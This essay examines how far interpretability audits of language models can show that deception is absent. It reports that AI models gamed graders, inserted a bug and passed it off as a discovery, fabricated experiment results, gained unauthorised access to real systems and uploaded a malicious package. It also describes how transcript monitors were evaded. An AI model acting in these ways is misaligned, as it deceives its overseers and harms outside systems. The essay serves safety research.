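| Planted flaws, all found | Highest miss rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence |
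|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

No human team will audit 299 models for one exercise, though agents might. Even then, the number of models can overstate the amount of evidence. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each trained into four models. If an agent found the hidden behaviour in all 56 and the results were independent, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5%. But if an agent that catches a behaviour in one model nearly always catches it in the other three, the benchmark is closer to 14 tests, and the limit is about 19%.

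## Concluding that something dangerous is absent

An audit team with a good record of finding planted flaws may search a new model and find no mechanism for deceiving users. The conclusion that the model has no such mechanism is much harder to support than the claim that a particular feature tracks deception. The team can check the claim about the feature by testing that one feature, and if that claim is right, it stays right whatever the rest of the model contains.

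Readings of Linear B have the same advantage. Scholars know that *ti-ri-po-de* means two tripods, even though the word after it and many other tablets are still obscure. A claim that no Linear B tablet mentions a war would be much less secure, because a single unread tablet could disprove it. Eric Thompson's view that Maya inscriptions held little history was this kind of claim.

### Four premises

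To get from "we found nothing" to "there is nothing", the team needs four premises:

1. If the model had a mechanism for deceiving users, it would take the form that the team searched for.
2. The team's tool would register a mechanism of that form.
3. The inputs that the team used would trigger it.
4. The analyst would recognise it in the tool's output.

A model might lie by combining abilities that it also uses for honest work, such as predicting what a reader will believe. Every component involved would then have a correct, innocent description. A team that looks for a deception feature could miss this because it assumes that deception has a component of its own.

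Even if a separate feature exists, the tool may not detect it. Korznikov and colleagues tried four SAE designs on artificial activations, and three of them missed more than 90% of the known features.

A mechanism can also stay inactive throughout the search. Some developers use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained this way to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through something like a backdoor. An auditor who asked only the usual test questions would see more wrong answers and might think the knowledge was gone.

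The analyst can fail too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator a tool that turns a model's activations into lists of words. The model under investigation, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions that offered a reward for even numbers, and it gave an even number when asked for an odd one. The investigator had to decide whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected a test. The lists included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the investigator called the evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive".

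The premises are matters of degree, so we can give each one a probability. Suppose a real mechanism has a 90% chance of getting through each of the four steps, given that it got through the earlier ones. The audit's detection power, the probability that the team finds the mechanism, is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### Searching a substitute for the model

Researchers often search a simplified substitute instead of the model itself. An SAE's reconstruction of the activations is one example, and the transcoder that Goodfire trained to stand in for parts of GPT-2 is another. Researchers can test a mechanism they find in the substitute by intervening on the original model, but if they find none, they have nothing to test.

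A substitute could lose a mechanism that its training text never triggers. Suppose a model lies only when a prompt contains a certain rare phrase, and researchers train the substitute on text without that phrase. The substitute could match the model perfectly on that text and still contain nothing that produces the lies.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a version of the four-team auditing game's model, which secretly tried to please reward models. The researchers trained an SAE on ordinary text, without the invented documents about reward models' errors. AI agents using this SAE found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with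 an SAE whose training text included the documents, so what agents could find depended partly on the SAE's training text.

The missing idea seems to have been in the model's activations. A second tool, trained on the same kind of ordinary text and reading the same layer, produced descriptions that named it. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the tool from a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the documents, so the idea could have come from the tool itself. But Gurnee and colleagues also found the idea using another method. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked high at the start of the model's replies, even on prompts unrelated to its habits, and never did so in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method, the logit lens, found neither word in the same places. On this model, a team that relied on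 the logit lens or the SAE would have missed the objective.

### Natural language autoencoders

The tool that named the missing idea is a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It turns the activations for one token into a few short paragraphs of English, using two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer V, receives the activations h and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to work out what the activations were. Training adjusts both to reduce the error

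‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. They also checked whether the two networks had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

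NLAs have produced some useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian from early in the prompt, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in some code. It used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". The NLA described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

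The main safety result concerns evaluation awareness that a model does not state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

They chose 5% because the method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, or 4%, which they took as the level of background noise. With only 50 sessions, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The gap between some evaluations and real use is much wider. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, gives 26% for one coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real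 use, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. They conclude that the measure can be used to compare evaluations, but that a score of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

The most important result for an absence claim is that the NLA missed suspicion the model had stated in writing. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so the researchers could check the NLA against those statements. The NLA flagged suspicion in fewer responses than the model stated it in. Sampling explains part of this gap. If 20 tokens in a 4,000-token response concern the test, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 78% of the time. But the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention a test either.

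Other omissions depend on which layer and passages the auditor examines. An NLA trained on a later layer of the reward-pleasing model described individual habits but not the idea behind them. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for each token it processes, so covering a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical and auditors have to choose passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may respond to the trigger without being able to describe it.

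NLAs also make false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text did not mention. Statements about broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false statements. These findings cover only statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check, and nobody knows how often an NLA is wrong about a model's intentions.

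### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues take a simpler approach with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no second language model. It estimates which words the activations at some layer make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. To build it, they nudge the activations at that layer mathematically and calculate how the final layer would change. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to any one of them:

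J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

An auditor reads activations h by multiplying them by J and then applying the model's last step, which converts final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. Producing it takes much less compute than producing an NLA's description, but the list doesn't show how the words relate to one another.

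In one example, Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the list as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything suggesting deception.

Researchers also used the J-lens in a blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its word lists included "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt. The researchers then removed the directions for words like these from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds.

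Finding no blackmail in 180 runs would put the true rate below about 2%, by the same calculation as for planted flaws. That limit evidently applied only when the model could recognise the test. The 7% rate measured after removing these directions is not an estimate for real use either, because the removal may also have disrupted the model's ability to identify what is hypothetical or false.

The J-lens can miss things that a model represents. When the model read a sentence in the past tense, the reading from a probe for tense rose by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens mainly picks up what a model is actively reasoning with, and that well-practised routines can run without appearing in it. Deception might become such a routine if training rewarded it often enough. The J-lens can also list only single tokens, so "prompt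 injection" appears as two separate words, and a plan without a one-word name might not appear clearly. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the J-lens is enough to catch misaligned behaviour.

The two tools sometimes give different results. In the Russian example, the J-lens listed nothing specifically Russian at the early positions where the NLA's descriptions did, and an AI investigator that relied on the J-lens answered that no such representation was present. The faulty training data makes it more likely that the J-lens missed something than that the NLA's descriptions were wrong. The results agree better on evaluation awareness, where a score based on the J-lens separated positions the NLA had flagged from those it had not with an AUROC of 0.85. This is reassuring, but both tools come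 from Anthropic, and neither result was checked against an independent record of what the model had recognised.

Outside researchers have had some success with the J-lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicated on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. It describes the tool as likely to be useful but limited, with suggesting hypotheses during audits as one possible use.

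According to Scott, in *You Can See Inside the Model Now. You Still Can't Trust It*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said that something may be there even if it doesn't show up, and that auditing calls for more of a guarantee. Scott paraphrases the remark and gives no source. The remark may come from MIT Technology Review, which interviewed McGrath about the J-lens the week Anthropic published it and quoted a more favourable comment, that the work was "very good and interesting".

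### What a clean audit leaves

The chance that a model has a hidden flaw after passing an audit depends on three numbers: the chance of a flaw before the audit, the audit's detection power, and its false alarm rate, which is how often it flags a model that has no flaw. If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, an audit with 75% power catches 75 of them and passes 25. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes 855. Of the 880 models that pass, 25 are flawed, or about 2.8%.

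In general,

chance of a flaw after a clean audit = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance beforehand, d is the detection power and f is the false alarm rate. The table keeps p at 10% and f at 5%. Its second column gives the chance of success that each of the four steps would need if all four were equally reliable.

| Detection power | Chance of success needed at each step | Flawed models among those that pass | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
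|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | 70 of 925 | 7.6% |
| 75% | 93% | 25 of 880 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 97% | 10 of 865 | 1.2% |

With 30% power, a clean audit barely lowers the chance of a flaw. If the power were only 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, a clean result would leave that chance at exactly 10%.

The probability of deception before an audit matters as much as the audit's power to detect it. If an audit detects 75% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers that probability from 1% to about 0.3%, or from 50% to about 21%. People who start with different estimates can therefore accept the same audit result and still disagree about how likely the model is to be deceptive.

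A second audit helps if it can catch what the first one missed. Two clean audits with 75% power and independent errors would bring the 10% chance down to about 0.8%. If the second audit misses the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at about 3%. Both audits could miss the same flaws if the teams used the same SAE, or if their tools could only detect ideas that have a name.

How often audits detect natural flaws is mostly unknown. Auditing games measure detection rates only for planted flaws, and even those rates can be low. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that agents with an NLA but no training data identified the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs. To measure the miss rate on natural flaws, researchers would need to know which flaws the audits had missed. Detection rates may also fall after researchers measure them, because training a model against a reading tool can make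 the tool less informative.

### Scoring a detector without confirmed examples

Researchers face a version of this problem even when they test a detector on individual responses. In 2025, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lacked examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement may be a mistake, or part of a role that the user asked for. To call it deceptive, a researcher has to know something about what the model took to be true and what it was trying to achieve, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.

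A case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows how hard the labelling can be. Testers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar case in which "hiding" appeared on the J-lens list before the tool had returned anything. They present it among examples of deceptive or norm-violating intent, though they note that the instructions had described tool calls as private.

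Whether a detector's flag counts as a correct detection or a false alarm depends on how the benchmark labels the response, so labelling errors can considerably distort the detector's measured power. If 20 of 100 responses labelled deceptive are really honest mistakes, a perfect detector will flag only the other 80 and appear to have a power of 80%.

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by instructing a model to lie, but this tests the detector only on instructed lies, and probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another. Some natural cases are clearer. The model that inserted a bug and presented it as a discovery left a record of both steps, so there is little doubt that its report was misleading. Such cases are valuable, but researchers find them because the deception is visible in the model's behaviour. A detector that catches all of them might still miss deception that leaves no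 visible trace, where an internal search is most needed.

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, may be easier to study because a reviewer can often confirm it by reading the code the model wrote. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and probes that detect it. Measuring a detector's power on natural examples is a realistic goal for a behaviour like this.

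### When a null result is good evidence

A clean audit is still useful evidence. If an audit is more likely to flag a flawed model than a sound one, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw. With 75% power, it cuts the 10% chance by nearly three-quarters. Behavioural tests cannot prove absence either, and few people would ignore them for that reason. No other safety test provides certainty, so it would be unreasonable to require it of internal evidence.

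A claim that something dangerous is absent is strongest when it is narrow and backed by a control. If an auditor planted the objective of pleasing reward models in copies of a new model, confirmed that the J-lens detected it in nearly all of them, and then found nothing in the original, that would be good evidence that the original has no objective of that kind. It would be much weaker evidence against deception that works in some other way.

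An auditor who is unsure of the detection power can include that uncertainty in the calculation. For example, a team might measure 75% power on planted flaws but think the power on natural flaws is equally likely to be 75% or 30%. The average is 52.5%. With the same 10% starting point and 5% false alarm rate, the chance that a flaw is present after a clean audit is about 5.3%, nearly twice the figure the team would get by assuming that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

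## How developers turn internal evidence into a safety judgement

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide how dangerous it is without knowing what most of its components do. Anthropic sets out its reasoning in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model and describes the tests the company ran on it. In a risk report, the company argues for a rating of how likely one or more models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Both use evidence from inside the models, mostly to support conclusions based on the models' behaviour.

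### How Anthropic reached "very low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions on its own, such as tampering with safety research, that would contribute to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk as very low but not completely negligible.

The rating was based on Opus 4's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and Anthropic's monitoring and security. Anthropic (2025) warned that losing any one of these could raise the risk substantially. Much of the reassurance came from what Opus 4 could not do. In one test, it had to finish a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, but when it reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the task.

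In the pilot report, Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 might only be pretending to be unreliable. It thought this very unlikely, partly because its models had improved gradually over several generations. Without that history, the company would have hoped to rely more on evidence from the model's internals.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gave less weight to experience with earlier models because the jump in ability was larger than before. The new model completed a harmful side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time even while writing out long reasoning, which earlier models had almost never done. A technical error had also let the code that scores answers see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. This could have taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning, but Anthropic did not know whether it had.

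Anthropic judged the model's risk by elimination. Its tests found that the model sometimes took reckless shortcuts on difficult tasks, but found no hidden goals. Either the model had no other dangerous tendencies, or it had concealed them, or the tests had not triggered them. Anthropic thought concealment unlikely because the model was bad at keeping secrets. It thought the tests had probably not missed much because they included extensive real use inside the company. It concluded with moderate confidence that the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies, and rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

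Internal evidence was secondary in this argument. In a method Anthropic calls realism steering, researchers suppressed the model's representations related to being tested and repeated some of the behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, which suggests that the model's good results in those areas did not depend on recognising the test. Anthropic conceded that it had no direct evidence that the method would reveal misalignment of this kind. It also had not used the method in its most realistic test settings.

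In the overall assessment, Anthropic wrote that realism steering had not increased "risk-relevant behavior". This is consistent with the earlier result because the rating excluded deliberate misuse by people. But someone who read only the overall assessment would not learn that the model had become more willing to help with misuse.

The update discloses more about the audit's ability to detect misalignment. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models in four exercises. The audits succeeded in the first three but missed the model in the fourth. That model introduced bugs into code only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions, and nobody had trained it to hide this behaviour. If we treat the exercises as four independent tests, one miss in four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 75%. Anthropic's monitoring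 of models in use, a separate safeguard, did detect this model.

### The change to "low"

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported the more worrying finding that the model internally represented some destructive actions as transgressive while taking them. If that reading is right, some of the damage was not an innocent mistake, and teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not have been enough to prevent it. But the finding does not show how the model would behave in other situations or what role the representation played in its choices.

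On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside partner's misconfigured test environment had given them internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

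In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but said it had raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence. That distinction seems too sharp, because the rating depends on Anthropic's tests, and the incidents were evidence about how well those tests anticipate harmful behaviour, even though they may have revealed little about whether the models had hidden goals.

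The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the uncertainty justified the higher rating but doubted some of the arguments behind it. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would probably detect a model that was misaligned across many situations, but it did not find the break-ins until it searched old transcripts after similar events at OpenAI. Anthropic could answer that its main monitoring system did not cover most evaluations, as it had acknowledged in April, but the break-ins still happened within that known gap.

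Neither rating is numerical. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic did not think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. An outsider can see that the company became less confident but can't calculate by how much.

### What Anthropic knew before the incidents

In a September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, a fault it calls biased reasoning.

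Milder cases of both had appeared in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. But Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and its tests had never combined mixed signals about whether a scenario was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

The June finding about transgressive actions was at least compatible with what happened, but Anthropic's assessment does not present it as a warning that the company ignored. Nor does it report that an internal search for biased reasoning found none. The incidents therefore count against the audit as a whole, but it is hard to say how much they count against interpretability in particular.

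The assessment also describes a decision that turned out badly, Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The other, trained without those tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic chose the second version because the difference was within the variation it had seen between training runs and employees found that version much more usable.

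Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of the model on a wider set of them and measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The copy averaged about 2.8, and the released model about 4.1. When Anthropic decided to leave the tasks out, its tests could not distinguish a small real difference from noise, and it acted as if there were no important difference.

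### Ten patterns in the September system card

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same network with different safeguards. Anthropic put its analyses of the model's internals in a section on whether its alignment assessment was reliable, because a clever enough model might hide its intentions during behavioural tests.

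For these analyses, an AI investigator based on Claude read transcripts using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into English descriptions. The investigator looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond what its behaviour showed. Claude then sorted the findings into ten patterns, which people reviewed.

Several of the patterns sound serious. In one, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested it had already decided. In another, it took a consequential step the user had not asked for, while internally representing the user as having approved it. In a third, it broke a rule, sometimes by getting around a control, and described the step as routine.

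An internal reading can add information that a transcript lacks. In one example, a user asked the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. The model wrote that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", but it had no tools for running code. The transcript alone was enough to show that the claim was false, but not whether the model had fabricated the result or was confused, which matters for deciding what to fix. The NLA described the model as inventing the experiment, which suggests fabrication.

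Anthropic concluded that the patterns were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. A reader might take this to mean more than the evidence supports. The investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the analysis could help explain known problems but was not designed to find a goal that left no trace in the model's behaviour. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version.

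This section of the card does not state the coverage that Barez and colleagues ask for, the number of transcripts, or how often any of the ten patterns occurred, so readers cannot tell whether these mismatches are rare.

The comparison with earlier models is also less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic had just raised its risk rating after an earlier model, Mythos 5, caused serious damage through kinds of misalignment the company already knew about. A new model with the same faults could cause similar damage if it had the opportunity.

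Internal findings had little visible effect on the rating. Anthropic wrote that nothing in the alignment chapter implied more risk than Mythos 5 had posed. It also updated its estimates of whether the new model could evade oversight, noted that it had less experience using the model internally, and kept the rating at "low".

### Reading Mythos 5 after the break-in

Anthropic used internal evidence more intensively after the incidents, when it had a specific question to answer. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September, it regretted drawing such a strong conclusion from what the model had written about itself.

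Behavioural experiments were the main reason its view changed. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the session separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classed 79% of the evidence as real, while the model in the original session had clearly done so for only about 1%. The researchers also replayed parts of the session with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that possibility but hardly changed its actions. It dropped its original plan to upload the package only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated route.

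Evidence from internal tools supported the same conclusion, but less clearly. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the NLA's descriptions suggested it was real. Anthropic had excluded cases where the surrounding text raised the possibility that the environment was real, because the NLA might have picked up the idea from that text. The figure would be easier to interpret beside the rate for sessions where the environment really was simulated, since an NLA that often describes environments as real would produce some of these cases anyway.

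A second tool, the template lens, did have a matched control. It measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" showed up at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in the control text. This is consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down, but the difference is small.

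Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were making excuses to continue. It found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers from Mythos 5, or about 4%. The company notes that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may reflect only that the answer argues for continuing, not why the model gave it.

For an unreleased research model involved in another incident, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model carried on. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but its strength depends on the number of answers. If Anthropic used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a signal that appears in 5% of answers would be missing from all 15 about half the time.

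Anthropic was appropriately modest in calling the internal results on Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own but weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The company still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its internal tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting what a model writes. That is understandable, but relying on written reasoning had just led the company to the wrong conclusion.

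The uncertainty matters in practice for newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test because the testing system tried to provoke such actions. In every harmful run, Mythos 5.1 said, correctly, that it thought its environment was simulated. A reliable reading of the model's internals could help show whether it would have acted differently if it had thought the systems were real. Anthropic did not repeat its detailed follow-up analyses on these runs.

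### How reliable could internal tests become?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a much higher goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for the equivalent of a brain scan with a high chance of finding problems such as deception and power-seeking, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared interpretability to a test set and other alignment methods to the training set. The comparison implies that developers should not train a model to produce good readings, because the readings would no longer be an independent check.

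Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current methods leave too much unexplained to rule out deception in a very capable model. He did not think behavioural tests could provide high reliability either, so he saw interpretability as one useful layer of defence among several.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to compress their workings into an explanation a person can follow. They noted that years of work on individual components had produced few practical results. They preferred to study and control larger patterns of activity across the network that represent a concept.

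The evidence in Anthropic's documents partly avoids this objection. In realism steering, researchers change a broad representation and observe how the model behaves, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. NLAs also don't require an account of every component. But neither method solves Nanda's problem, since a model could still have a dangerous tendency that the method misses. Nothing Anthropic published between April and September 2026 comes close to the reliable scan Amodei described, and the company does not claim that its results do.

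Developers still have good reason to examine a model's internals. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and developers have a greater need for a method that can detect when the two differ. Internal tests may have the same limitation, since a reading taken in one context may not hold in another.

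### Layers that fail together

The argument for using several layers of checks is that a flaw has to get past all of them. Two audits that each miss 25% of flaws will together miss about 6% (0.25 × 0.25) if their misses are independent, but still 25% if they miss the same flaws.

Most pairs of audits probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the share of flaws that neither audit could ever detect, and suppose the audits are independent on the rest. The share that both miss is

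s + (0.25 − s)² ÷ (1 − s)

| Flaws that neither audit can detect | Flaws that both audits miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% |

When audits share a blind spot, adding more of them soon makes little difference. If two audits are both unable to detect the same 10% of flaws and together miss 12.5%, a third with the same limitation lowers the combined miss rate only to about 10.4%, and no number of further audits like these could bring it below 10%.

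Anthropic's investigation shows both kinds of layering. The company checked which of its existing safeguards, if switched on, would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Classifier that blocks risky actions by coding agents | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
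| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged it |

The coding-agent classifier was weak on the research model, and the transcript monitor was weak on Mythos 5. They failed on different incidents, so using both would have helped. The cyber classifiers did best, but mainly because they block offensive hacking in general. They stopped each session within the first 7,000 tokens, after the instructions had described a hacking exercise. Anthropic normally leaves them off in such tests because they would also flag legitimate exercises.

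In these cyber classifiers, a probe on the model's activations first screens traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model for a decision. Internal evidence is easier to use here than in a risk rating because the probe only has to track a topic, rather than establish what the model intends or that some mechanism is absent. Developers can also measure the probe's misses and false alarms on labelled examples.

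The transcript monitor's failure on Mythos 5 revealed a blind spot it shared with Anthropic's staff. The monitor read the model's written reasoning, which described the internet as simulated, and treated the attack as permitted. Staff had been too ready to accept the same explanation in July. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

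Removing the reasoning everywhere would cause the monitor to miss some incidents. It flagged nothing in the research model's incident when given only the actions, because it depended on the model writing that it had caused harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, since each version catches something the other misses.

Internal readings could provide another layer with different weaknesses, because they do not depend on the model describing itself honestly. It is uncertain how different those weaknesses are, since Claude acted as the investigator and sorted the findings in the September card, and NLAs are built from copies of the model they describe. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 rated bad transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This effect is small, but a second Claude grader might show the same bias.

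### Other developers and outside assessors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also based published safety judgements largely on behaviour. For GPT-5's 2025 system card, OpenAI measured deception with a monitor that read the model's written reasoning, and reported signs of it in about 2% of responses, down from about 5% for an earlier model. This evidence is useful, but it has the weakness that the Mythos 5 incident later exposed in Anthropic's monitor. OpenAI published internal evidence separately that year, in research on features that control whether a model adopts a harmful persona.

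Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes tests of whether the model had the stealth and situational awareness it would need to undermine oversight. A poor score is reassuring for the same reason as Opus 4's failure to keep a secret, and that reassurance likewise weakens as models improve. These documents are at least a year old, so they do not show how much weight either company now gives to internal evidence.

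Outsiders have usually seen much less than the developer. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, the independent evaluator METR had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days. METR's assessment of the model's research abilities relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR said it was not verifying whether Anthropic had followed its own policies.

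Deeper access has produced more awkward findings. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the transcript monitor that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. The monitor caught 14 of 15 kinds of attack written by AI models, but almost none of the attempts that used the best human strategy. Anthropic included the result in its April update and argued that the model was unlikely to discover such a strategy on its own. After the break-ins, Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

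Both companies extended such access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

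These arrangements make it harder for a developer to overlook an inconvenient result, but they do not guarantee an independent reading of the model. An assessor who uses the developer's NLA on the same transcripts will inherit its omissions, much as the cuneiform translators of 1857 inherited errors from the sign values they shared. Assessors could add more by choosing their own prompts, training their own tools on the released version of the model, and testing those tools on flaws the developer has planted without telling them.
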